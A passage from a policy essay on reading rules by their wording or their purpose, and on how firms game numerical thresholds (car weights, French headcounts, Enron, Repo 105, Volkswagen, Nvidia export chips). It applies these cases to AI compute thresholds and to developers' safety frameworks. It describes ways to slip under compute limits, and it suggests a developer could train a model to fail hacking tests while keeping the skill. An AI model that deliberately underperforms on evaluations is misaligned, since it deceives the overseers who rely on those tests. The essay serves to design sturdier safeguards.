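A later study compared breaking a rule's wording with breaking its purpose. Sixty people read that cars with a special licence plate may use disabled parking spaces. Half imagined that they were disabled but had borrowed a friend's car without the plate, and the other half that they had the plate but no disability. In the first group, 57% thought they deserved a ticket, compared with 33% in the second. Garcia and colleagues emphasise the 33%, since the law as written would not have penalised anyone in the second group. The wording still seems to have mattered at least as much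 as the purpose, though with thirty people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

In the group with the plate but no disability, 80% agreed that they had violated the law's intention. This means many of them recognized the abuse but wouldn't have punished it. If a developer games its own threshold, the public might similarly agree that the release defeated the policy's purpose without agreeing that the company had broken a promise or should be punished. Critics who want a penalty would have a stronger case if the policy itself prohibited gaming.

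### Why strangers settle on the words

A much larger project, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), tested how widespread this preference for the wording is. Its experiments had 5,794 participants in total and included a survey across 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the stories, about a law meant to prevent accidents that punishes any driver whose breath test finds a trace of alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash that contains alcohol, which breaks only the wording of the law, and another has taken ecstasy, which defeats only its purpose.

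The wording mattered more overall, though how much more varied markedly between countries. Legal experts followed it more closely than other people did because they were more willing to set aside their moral opinion of what the driver had done. The smaller 2020 survey had found no such difference. The figures for its legally trained participants were 58% and 25%, close to those for the whole sample. The 2022 result is probably more reliable because the project was larger, but legal training clearly doesn't have the same effect on every group.

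Hannikainen and colleagues then tested a possible reason for the preference. They paired participants in a game that gave them an incentive to reach the same answer without communicating, and the players followed the literal meaning more closely. People know that they disagree about whether an act was wrong, but they can expect a stranger to have read the same words. The wording becomes a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. *Coordinating in the shadow of the law* reports a similar effect outside interpretation. In an experiment on a property dispute, a legal rule changed what people did only if they had some need to coordinate with each other.

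The game rewarded players for agreeing, whether or not their answer was a good one. Two players would win if they both let the ecstasy driver go, even though this would not make the road safer. The coordination argument for literal reading is therefore strongest where agreement is valuable in itself, such as when two rival developers each promise to pause at a certain capability as long as the other does. Each then needs to predict how the other will read the promise. A developer deciding alone about an unusual model has nobody to coordinate with, so it benefits much less from a focal point.

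Words also work as a focal point only if people understand them in the same way. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) compared people's own judgements of what words mean with two tools that judges often use to find ordinary meaning, dictionaries and large collections of everyday text. Neither tool reliably matched people's judgements, and the two tools often disagreed. Dictionary definitions tended to produce broad readings, while usage data pointed to typical examples. A developer could exploit that difference without mentioning purpose. If its threshold covers only attacks carried out without human assistance, it could choose a broad definition of "human assistance" and argue that its model always had some. Defining the important words in the framework would leave less room for this.

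### A rule's purpose or the reader's morals

In all the stories so far, the rule had a decent aim. Participants who departed from its wording might therefore have been following the rule-maker's purpose, or might just have been approving of good behaviour and condemning bad. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) separated the two explanations in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* by inventing rules with wicked purposes.

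In the first experiment, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland read four stories. In one, a power plant admits only trained staff to its control room. Some students learned that the rule was there to prevent accidents, and others that it was there to hide cruel research on radiation. In the version about hidden research, a human rights activist completes the training and goes in. The activist follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, so a reader who wanted to serve the rule-maker's aim would call this a violation.

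The students mostly didn't read the rules that way. Their ratings of rule-breaking rose by about two points on a seven-point scale when the character's action defeated a good purpose, but only by about a third of a point, which could have been chance, when it defeated a bad one. The students' disapproval of what the character did accounted for the difference. Across six experiments with 2,473 participants, moral judgements of this kind helped explain why people departed from a rule's words. Participants departed more from the words when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect.

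This makes purposive reading by a developer look riskier, even if everyone involved is honest. The earlier worked example divided readers into impartial and self-interested. An engineer who sincerely believes a new model will speed up medical research would count as impartial by motive, but may decide cases much as a self-interested reader would, because releasing the model seems good to them and so doesn't feel like a violation. The same tendency could lead a colleague who thinks the race to build AI is reckless to see violations everywhere. If the company asks either of them to "follow the purpose", it may learn little more than whether they approve of the release.

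The finding about reflection suggests leaving some time between receiving a test result and making a determination. But the time limits in an online survey only weakly resemble a launch deadline, and a company can also use the extra time to come up with a better excuse.

### Aiming at a number

Company accounts are useful for studying how people read rules when they have a stake in the result, because managers often benefit when the figures look good. A precise accounting standard might require a company to count a lease as debt if it lasts at least 75% of the equipment's useful life. A less precise one might require this if the company has taken on most of the risks and benefits of owning the equipment. According to *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, which reviews earlier work and adds an experiment, the evidence doesn't support the expectation that precise standards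 reduce manipulation by leaving less to judgement.

In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) gave chief financial officers a reporting decision under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company. They also agreed with each other more, which is surprising because literal wording helped people agree in the coordination game. Officers with the precise standard could follow either its wording or the economic reality of the deal, and they probably agreed less because they differed in how willing they were to exploit the gap between the two.

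The experiment also varied the strength of the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts. A strong committee made officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no detectable effect under the imprecise one. If AI developers behave similarly, strong oversight matters more for a numerical threshold than for a vague one.

Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, found a pattern among 96 accounting students similar to that among the finance chiefs. Students with a motive to report aggressively were more likely to do so under rules with numerical thresholds than under broad principles, although students may not behave like experienced managers.

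Experiments can't show how often this happens in practice. *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports a survey of 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms, who recalled 515 cases in which they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported profits. Managers tended to structure transactions around precise standards and to rely more on favourable judgements when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to require a correction when managers used the method that suited the standard. Vague wording therefore didn't prevent manipulation, though it changed how managers went about it. The survey covers only attempts that auditors at one firm noticed and remembered, so it probably misses the cleverest ones.

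A finance chief who stretches a vague standard has to worry that auditors, regulators or shareholders' lawyers may later disagree. That worry is a plausible reason for the caution that Agoglia and colleagues observed. An AI developer interpreting its own voluntary policy has much less of it, so the finding doesn't show that developers should simply replace their numbers with standards. Cianci and Tsakumis (2023), in *Principles-based standards and accountants’ financial reporting judgments*, studied a restraint that comes from accountants' own work experience. They traced the recommendations of more experienced accountants partly to a different judgement about conservatism, the practice of not overstating a company's position. Few people have yet had the chance to build similar experience with capability thresholds.

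Precise words help strangers agree and managers plan because everyone can predict how the words will apply. Two players in a coordination game use that prediction to match their answers, and a manager uses it to sign a lease for 74% of the equipment's life. Unlike the players, who couldn't change the facts of the story, the manager could choose the length of the lease. A developer is more like the manager, because it controls the model and usually the test. It could keep the benefits of a precise threshold and reduce the opportunity for gaming by publishing the pass mark but letting an outside tester choose the exercises and keep them secret.

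### From a vignette to a product launch

A vignette tells its readers what happened and usually what the rule is for, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold often has to work out both. Its safety committee might have to judge from incomplete test results whether the model can break into hardened systems, and members may remember different reasons for the threshold. *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* applies the theory of motivated reasoning to this kind of problem. The theory holds that people tend to reason towards the conclusion that benefits them, and that ambiguous information gives them more room to do it. Survey participants with clear facts and nothing to gain may therefore look more faithful to a rule's words than a company would be.

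They also answer alone and only once, about an act that has already happened. A company decides in meetings, where a sceptical colleague might correct a biased reading or a senior executive might silence the sceptic. It can also run the test again or amend the policy, which no vignette allows. Some of these differences could make a developer more likely to excuse itself and others less likely, so the percentages above can't be used to predict how often it would.

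Experiments with real money are a little closer to the situation AI developers face. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* had 750 Americans watch a light move along a row of 100 squares and told them to select the brightest square. Squares further to the right paid more, so participants could break the rule by a little or a lot. After a first choice, they saw what an earlier participant had chosen. The title reflects the concern that violations can spread and grow. *Why people follow rules* also warns that frequent violations may make breaking a rule more socially acceptable. AI developers watch each other closely, so one company's generous reading of a threshold could make the next company's easier to defend. But participants in the light experiment knew exactly what the rule required and chose whether to obey it, whereas a developer can persuade itself that it has obeyed.

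A more direct experiment would give professional model testers the same ambiguous results and a real framework, and promise a randomly chosen half of them a bonus if the model is released. The difference between the two groups' determinations would measure how much the bonus changes their reading of the framework. Repeating the experiment with a bright line and then a standard would show which better limits that effect.

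## What firms do when a rule has a sharp edge

Experiments on accountants suggest that managers aim at precise numbers, but a few hundred answers can't show how common this is across an industry. Economists can sometimes measure how common it is from official records if a duty starts at an exact size or weight. Suppose a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees. If no firm cared about the law, there would be slightly fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, and slightly fewer again with 51. If some firms avoid the law, there will be more firms than expected with 49 employees, an excess economists call bunching, and fewer than expected with 50 or slightly more.

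### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and the targets change in steps. In the 2000s a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, but at 1,520 kilograms the target dropped to 10.5. Each carmaker had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so making a car heavier could help the company comply.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for a surplus of cars at the rule's weight steps in government records of new cars. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bands and estimated how many would have been in each band without the rule by fitting a smooth curve that ignored the bands at the steps. The surplus cars had presumably started out lighter, so Ito and Sallee raised the curve in the lighter bands until its total matched the real number of cars. At 1,520 kilograms, the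 records for 2001 to 2008 contained 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted.

Ito and Sallee estimate that makers had added weight to about 10% of cars, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the surpluses moved from the old weights to the new ones, which is the best evidence that the rule caused them. Nobody had lied about a car's weight, but the rule was meant to save fuel, and heavier cars burn more of it. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation, the added weight would cause 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

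### Forty-nine employees in France

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, found a bulge of firms just below that size in tax records. Firms also tended to stay there. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the firm size distribution that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

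Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, doubted that these firms had stayed small. Employers state their own headcount on the tax form, and a wrong answer carries no tax penalty. The spike at 49 vanished when the researchers counted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. About half of firms just below the threshold had understated their size, compared with about 70% of those just above it. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that is hard to explain as careless counting.

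Declaring a false headcount seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The headcount that legally triggers the duties is hard to calculate, so unions and employees often had only the published number to rely on. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* headcount passed 49.

The two teams disagree about how much of the response was real. Garicano and colleagues saw a smaller jump in their own version of the payroll data, but their cost estimates were similar because they depend mainly on a shortage of larger firms. Askenazy and colleagues, however, have the better explanation for the spike. A regulator that relied on AI developers' own figures for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) could make the same mistake, because a cluster of models just below a limit might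 mean that developers were training smaller models or only that they were reporting smaller numbers.

### Three ways to satisfy a rule and defeat it

In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan examined what they called creative compliance, in which companies used the exact wording of tax and accounting rules to escape the rules' purpose. It differs from evasion because the company expects to be able to defend its conduct, at least formally. The best-known corporate scandals are rarely pure examples, since companies that start by working close to a rule's wording often end up breaking the rule.

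The energy company Enron organised much of its finance around a 3% accounting threshold. American rules let a company keep another entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had an at-risk investment in it worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that supplied the outside money. A committee of Enron's board described in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) how some of these entities promised to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value. But the entities would have to pay mostly with Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. The committee believed these deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

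Enron did not always meet even the 3% requirement. In 1997 it needed an outside investor for an entity called Chewco, could not find one, and financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. It kept the debts off its books anyway. According to Powers and colleagues, correcting this and a similar failure added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. The 3% rule had encouraged the scheme, but it also made Chewco easy to condemn once somebody checked, whereas showing what was wrong with the insurance deals took an argument about their economic substance. In 2003 American standard-setters stopped relying on the 3% figure and told companies to ask who would bear most of an entity's losses.

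Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, recorded some of its borrowing as sales. Banks often raise cash for a few days by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back, a deal known as a repo, which accountants normally treat as a loan. In a deal it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than in an ordinary repo. It argued that the cash was too little to guarantee that it could get the securities back, and so recorded the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of a quarter, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

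In the second quarter of 2008 Lehman used Repo 105 deals to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet. On its own net measure, it reported assets of 12.1 times its capital, when the true figure was 13.9. The deals cost more than ordinary repos with much the same trading partners, a strong sign that Lehman wanted the accounting result rather than the cash. No American law firm would confirm that the deals were sales, so Lehman ran them through London, relying on an opinion under English law. It is still arguable whether the accounting standard allowed this, but Lehman told investors that it treated all its repos as loans, which was untrue. Standard-setters removed the provision about collateral in 2011.

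In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to fail a familiar style of hacking exercise while leaving its underlying skill intact.

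European law already banned such "defeat devices", but made an exception for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the car safe to drive. Carmakers argued that the full pollution controls slowly clogged and wore out engine parts, which is damage in the ordinary sense. In December 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected that reading in a French case and held that the exception covers only sudden damage that puts people in immediate danger while driving. Almost any cut in pollution controls could spare an engine some wear, so the carmakers' reading would have left little of the ban.

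The court went further in July 2022, in three Austrian cases about an update Volkswagen had installed to replace the original software. After the update, the cars cleaned their exhaust fully only when it was between 15°C and 33°C outside. Much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. The court ruled that a device that had to operate for most of the year in normal driving could never qualify for the exception, even if it did prevent sudden danger, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. In both rulings, the judges used the law's purpose to reject a looser reading that manufacturers had based on a broad ordinary meaning of its words.

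### Chips designed around an export limit

The closest AI case concerns the chips used to train models. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep China from using them for military AI and supercomputers. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 chip needed a licence because it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and scored 4,992, based on 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

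By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link speed of 400. It later did the same with its newer H100, selling the H800 in China. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering the link speed alone.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Met October 2022 limits? | Met main October 2023 limits? |
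|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 (introduced after the 2023 rule) | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia had a fair defence. The government had published the limits so that sellers would know what they could export, and Nvidia had weakened one of the two features it named. Link speed matters because thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange results. But the slower link was a small obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips had less data to exchange. Under the literal reading, Nvidia could sell chips that did much of what the government wanted to prevent.

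The government responded in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the rule and requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, which stopped sellers from replacing one large restricted chip with several small ones. A lower tier, with its own notification procedure, covered chips scoring from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and some smaller but denser ones.

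Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which was 32 points below the lower tier, and its density was low enough to keep it out of the other categories. It was much slower than the H100 at raw calculation but could move data to and from memory faster, which is useful for running a finished model. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

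It was April 2025 before the US government, by then under a new administration, told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 chip, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Officials used their discretion to tighten the controls without waiting for a general rewrite. But a few months later they agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue from its Chinese sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

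A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 made chips eligible for case-by-case approval if they had a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is eligible, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. This rule is harder to exploit than the 2022 rule because a chip that reaches either limit is ineligible, but its limits are far more permissive. Between 2022 and 2026, the drafting of the rules improved, while the policy alternated between stricter and looser.

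### Ways round a training-compute threshold

Several AI laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could build a more capable model without crossing such a threshold, but it doesn't report cases of developers doing so. It was written before the revocation of a US executive order that set a federal reporting threshold.

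The crudest method is to split the work. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, call it finished, and then use another 6 × 10^24 on what it calls fine-tuning. Neither stage crosses the EU's threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds it. Like Repo 105, this depends on how the activity is labeled. It probably fails in the EU, where the law counts "cumulative" compute, and California's law also counts later fine-tuning.

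Counting everything would include the small changes that thousands of people make to existing models, usually with less than 1% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore proposed counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They took the figure from a published formula in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They judged that 2% was the smallest improvement anyone could reliably distinguish from noise. Cutting the error by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%.

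The proposal would separate most small adjustments from disguised retraining, and it adds repeated rounds together so that a developer can't stay under the limit by doing 10% twice. But it creates a new edge at 15%. The formula also describes general training on large amounts of text, whereas some kinds of fine-tuning improve a model far more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

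A second group of methods reuses what an existing model has learned. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one experiment the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest savings can reach about tenfold. Much of their evidence concerns the student's size, which is only a rough guide to how much compute it needed. They also describe related techniques in which a new system learns partly from an old one and can overtake it. When it does, the compute savings are two to five times.

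In the most worrying version, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, never sell it, and use it to teach a student model that needs only 3 × 10^24. The public would get a model well below the EU's threshold with much of the ability of one above it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either applying the duties to every student whose teacher was over the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option is better targeted, though a regulator would have to find out about the teacher. The second would cover many harmless models, because distillation is now a routine way to make AI cheaper.

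Developers can also expand a small trained model by adding untrained parts to it. In published experiments, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. With a 76% saving, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train takes 2.4 × 10^25.

The last method moves compute from training to inference, the work a model does each time somebody uses it. A model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. On the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. Each answer would cost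 up to 1,000 times as much, so a developer that did this only to escape a reporting duty would probably lose money.

### Avoidance, opportunity and drift

Nvidia demonstrably changed its chips in response to a threshold, cutting the link speed for one market to below the published limit soon after that market's rule appeared. There is no comparable public evidence for training compute. Developers routinely use several of the methods that could keep training compute below a threshold, but nobody has shown that a developer chose one in order to stay under a legal limit.

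Much of what looks like avoidance may be an unintended result of ordinary development choices. Developers have moved compute towards reasoning and later stages of training because this often buys more capability for the money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was more capable. A company that gave no thought to regulation could have made the same choice. Whatever the motive, capable models end up below a threshold that lawmakers chose to identify them. A regulator should therefore update the threshold in either case, but would need evidence of motive before treating the developer as a cheat.

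The bunching method won't supply that evidence. Ito and Sallee had more than 1,100 car models for each year, with weights recorded to the nearest 10 kilograms. At the end of 2024, only about 20 AI models appeared to be above the EU's line, and outsiders had to estimate the compute for many of them. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model at 9 × 10^24 operations is hard to tell from one at 1.1 × 10^25.

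An investigator would have to examine individual cases. Lehman paid extra for a deal whose main advantage was its accounting treatment, and a developer that chose a slower or more expensive training method with no technical benefit would deserve similar suspicion. The Japanese surpluses shifted when the steps were moved, and it would also be informative if a developer promptly changed its plans to suit a new compute threshold set by lawmakers. Internal messages about the threshold would be better evidence than either.

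### What can be said for a sharp edge

Clear thresholds make gaming easier to see. Researchers knew where to look for cars with added weight because the government had published the weight thresholds, and anyone could compare the link speed of Nvidia's A800 chip with the limit. If the 2022 rule had instead covered chips that would "significantly assist" Chinese AI, Nvidia would still have wanted to sell as much as it could, but it would have argued with the government in private licensing talks.

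Making the edge less sharp can hide the problem. American fuel-economy targets get gradually easier as a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, increases. Carmakers still have a reason to enlarge their cars, but the cars don't cluster at a particular size, so researchers find the effect harder to measure.

Defenders of bright lines can also point out that most firms don't redesign their business around every legal threshold. About 90% of Japanese cars, for example, showed no sign of added weight. The French evidence is less favorable to their case, since only about 60% of firms that reported having 50 employees had a works council or were trying to elect one. Some of the others may still have been within the year that the law gave them to comply, but a clear threshold evidently didn't ensure that firms met the obligations it triggered.

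The percentages are less reassuring for AI. If 10% of car models are too heavy, the harm is about 10% of what it would be if all of them were. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and one that avoided its duties might have the most dangerous model.

The effect of staying below a line also depends on what the firm changes. A developer that stops training early will have a weaker model, which may be much of what lawmakers wanted. The Japanese carmakers changed a feature that the rule used only to set the target, and made the real problem worse. A developer that distils a hidden teacher into a student is closer to the carmakers, because it reduces the compute in the student's records while keeping much of the capability that compute was a proxy for.

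### Moving the line, adding a measure or testing for purpose

Moving the threshold is the simplest fix and sometimes the right one. If new techniques let developers get the capability of a 10^25-operation model from 10^24 operations, lawmakers can lower the threshold without accusing any firm of wrongdoing. But a new threshold gives firms a new target, as Japan's new weight steps did. A regulator that moves the threshold only after each new product appears will also always be late, as with the A800 and H800, which were on sale for about a year.

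Adding a second measure makes a rule harder to avoid if *either* measure is enough to bring the duty into force, because a developer then has to stay below both thresholds. It also makes the rule more over-inclusive. The 2022 chip rule instead required both a high processing score *and* a fast link, so a seller could avoid it by reducing either. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 had a similar weakness. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered newly trained models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have spared smaller companies, but as chips became cheaper it would also have exempted models that had used just as much compute.

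A training compute threshold pairs naturally with a direct test of what the model can do. The developer in the earlier example could be required to apply its misuse filter if a model either passes 60 hacking exercises or took more than a stated amount of compute to train. The filter would then be required for a distilled model that stays below the compute threshold but passes the exercises, and for a model that was trained to fail the exercises but exceeds the threshold. A developer could avoid both triggers by distilling a model and then training it to fail the exercises, but it would have to do two suspicious things instead of one.

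The third repair is a purpose test, which can deal with methods that no drafter foresaw. Examples are the anti-avoidance doctrines that tax courts apply and the test that replaced the 3% rule Enron used, which asks who bears an entity's losses. McBarnet and Whelan warned that broad principles tend to turn back into detailed rules because companies press officials for certainty. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, put more hope in changing attitudes, so that companies stop seeing clever avoidance as a legitimate skill. That may be easier in AI than in tax, since many of the people who build models say they fear the dangers the rules address.

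A purpose test can also weaken a rule, depending on who applies it. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021) draws on interviews and focus groups with people in Britain during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some had broken lockdown rules but thought they had kept to the rules' spirit. They decided for themselves what a restriction was for and judged their own behaviour against that aim. A developer that leaves out a safeguard because its model "isn't really dangerous" reasons the same way. Officials can also stray from a rule's purpose. The power that let the US government restrict the H20 without rewriting the limits also let it license the same chip in return for a share of the revenue, a condition unrelated to the danger.

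The European emissions rulings are a better model for compute thresholds. The legislature wrote a ban with a narrow exception, and judges with no financial interest in car sales used the ban's purpose to keep the exception narrow. A compute law could likewise keep its numerical threshold but add that a developer may not escape it by splitting a training run or hiding a teacher model. An outside body would decide whether a developer had done so. It would need records, made before training began, of how much compute the developer planned to use, which older models it would draw on and why it had chosen that method. The body could then check the totals against data centre bills, much as Askenazy and colleagues checked tax forms against payroll.

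## How developers' frameworks word their triggers

Numbers are common in export controls and compute laws but rare in developers' own frameworks. The main exception is xAI, which makes the Grok models. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI can deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. The model's rate of dishonest answers must also be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its apparent beliefs when a user pressures it.

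These limits are easy to apply literally. On a set of 1,000 restricted questions, a model passes if it answers 49 and fails if it answers 50. But the limit on answers measures how well xAI's safeguards work, and gives little information about what the model could do without them. A model that could design a dangerous virus would pass if it refused nearly all the questions, and a thief who copied the model might be able to remove the refusals. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would also pass, but few people who worry about losing control of AI would find that reassuring.

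OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is not numerical. A model meets this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, in creating known threats. Other frameworks use similar language. The table compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains by using a model. The Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon texts show the range of wording but may not be current, because developers revise these documents often.

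| Developer and date of text | Example of a capability description | Proxy | Who decides | Required consequence | Exceptions | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | Company updates it as it learns more |
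| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce weapons experts | No fixed test; a written argument about risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's planned protections and a published risk report | Duties to delay depend on what competitors do | Board approves, after consulting a trust; published changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies | A reviewed safety case before release | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Periodic review |
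| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Expert testing and uplift studies | Senior leaders | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Abilities that other tools already provide do not count | Company expects to update it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on the system's answers more than on its capability | The limits are themselves benchmark scores | xAI, with staff assigned to each risk | Meet the limits before deployment | Trusted users may get fuller access | Company revises it; this text replaced a February draft |
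| Amazon, February 2025 | "Material uplift" that lets a non-expert produce and deploy a weapon | Benchmarks, expert testing and uplift studies | Senior leaders | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Uplift that public tools already provide does not count | Review at least once a year |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. On 1 September OpenAI still applied the existing framework to its model Astra. In November it published safeguards for the research, internal use and public release stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models will train without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards cover how staff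 handle a model rather than which capabilities count as dangerous. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December.

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest. Anthropic still used that version's distinction between observed and expected progress when it announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI research.

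### Dangerous compared with what?

Most of these thresholds measure a model against the help an attacker could get elsewhere. OpenAI fixes the comparison at "tools available in 2021". For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compare theirs with tools available now, so their thresholds move whenever someone releases a better model.

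Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021. A rival's public model raises this to 20%, and a developer's new model would raise it to 22%. The new model adds 17 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, which most people would call meaningful, but only two compared with the rival's model. If every developer used the latest public models as its baseline, a long series of small improvements could raise the novice's chance from 5% to 60% without any model crossing a threshold.

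A developer can reply that withholding its model would prevent very few attacks, since attackers could use a rival's. That may be true of a single release, but a moving baseline loosens a threshold over time even if nobody amends it or reads it generously. A fixed baseline avoids this, but testers eventually have to imagine how somebody would manage with tools that hardly anyone still uses.

### From a test score to a decision at OpenAI

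OpenAI first runs its automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It calls the preset scores on these tests "indicative thresholds". Staff put the results in a report, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. If they are above, the framework lists two next steps: the group can find that the model has crossed the real threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. Read literally, the list lets the group clear a model only when its scores are low, but OpenAI introduces the list with "can include", so the group could presumably dismiss a high score without more research. A one-way purposive reading would treat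 the list as complete and require a deep dive before the group cleared a high-scoring model.

The group's "holistic judgment" covers all the available evidence, including, in OpenAI's example, evidence about how robust the tests are. In the earlier hacking story, the group could disregard both one model's low score, caused by a ten-minute cut-off, and the other's high score, caused by leaked answers. This is a purposive reading that can count for or against finding that a model has crossed the threshold, and it is made by people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

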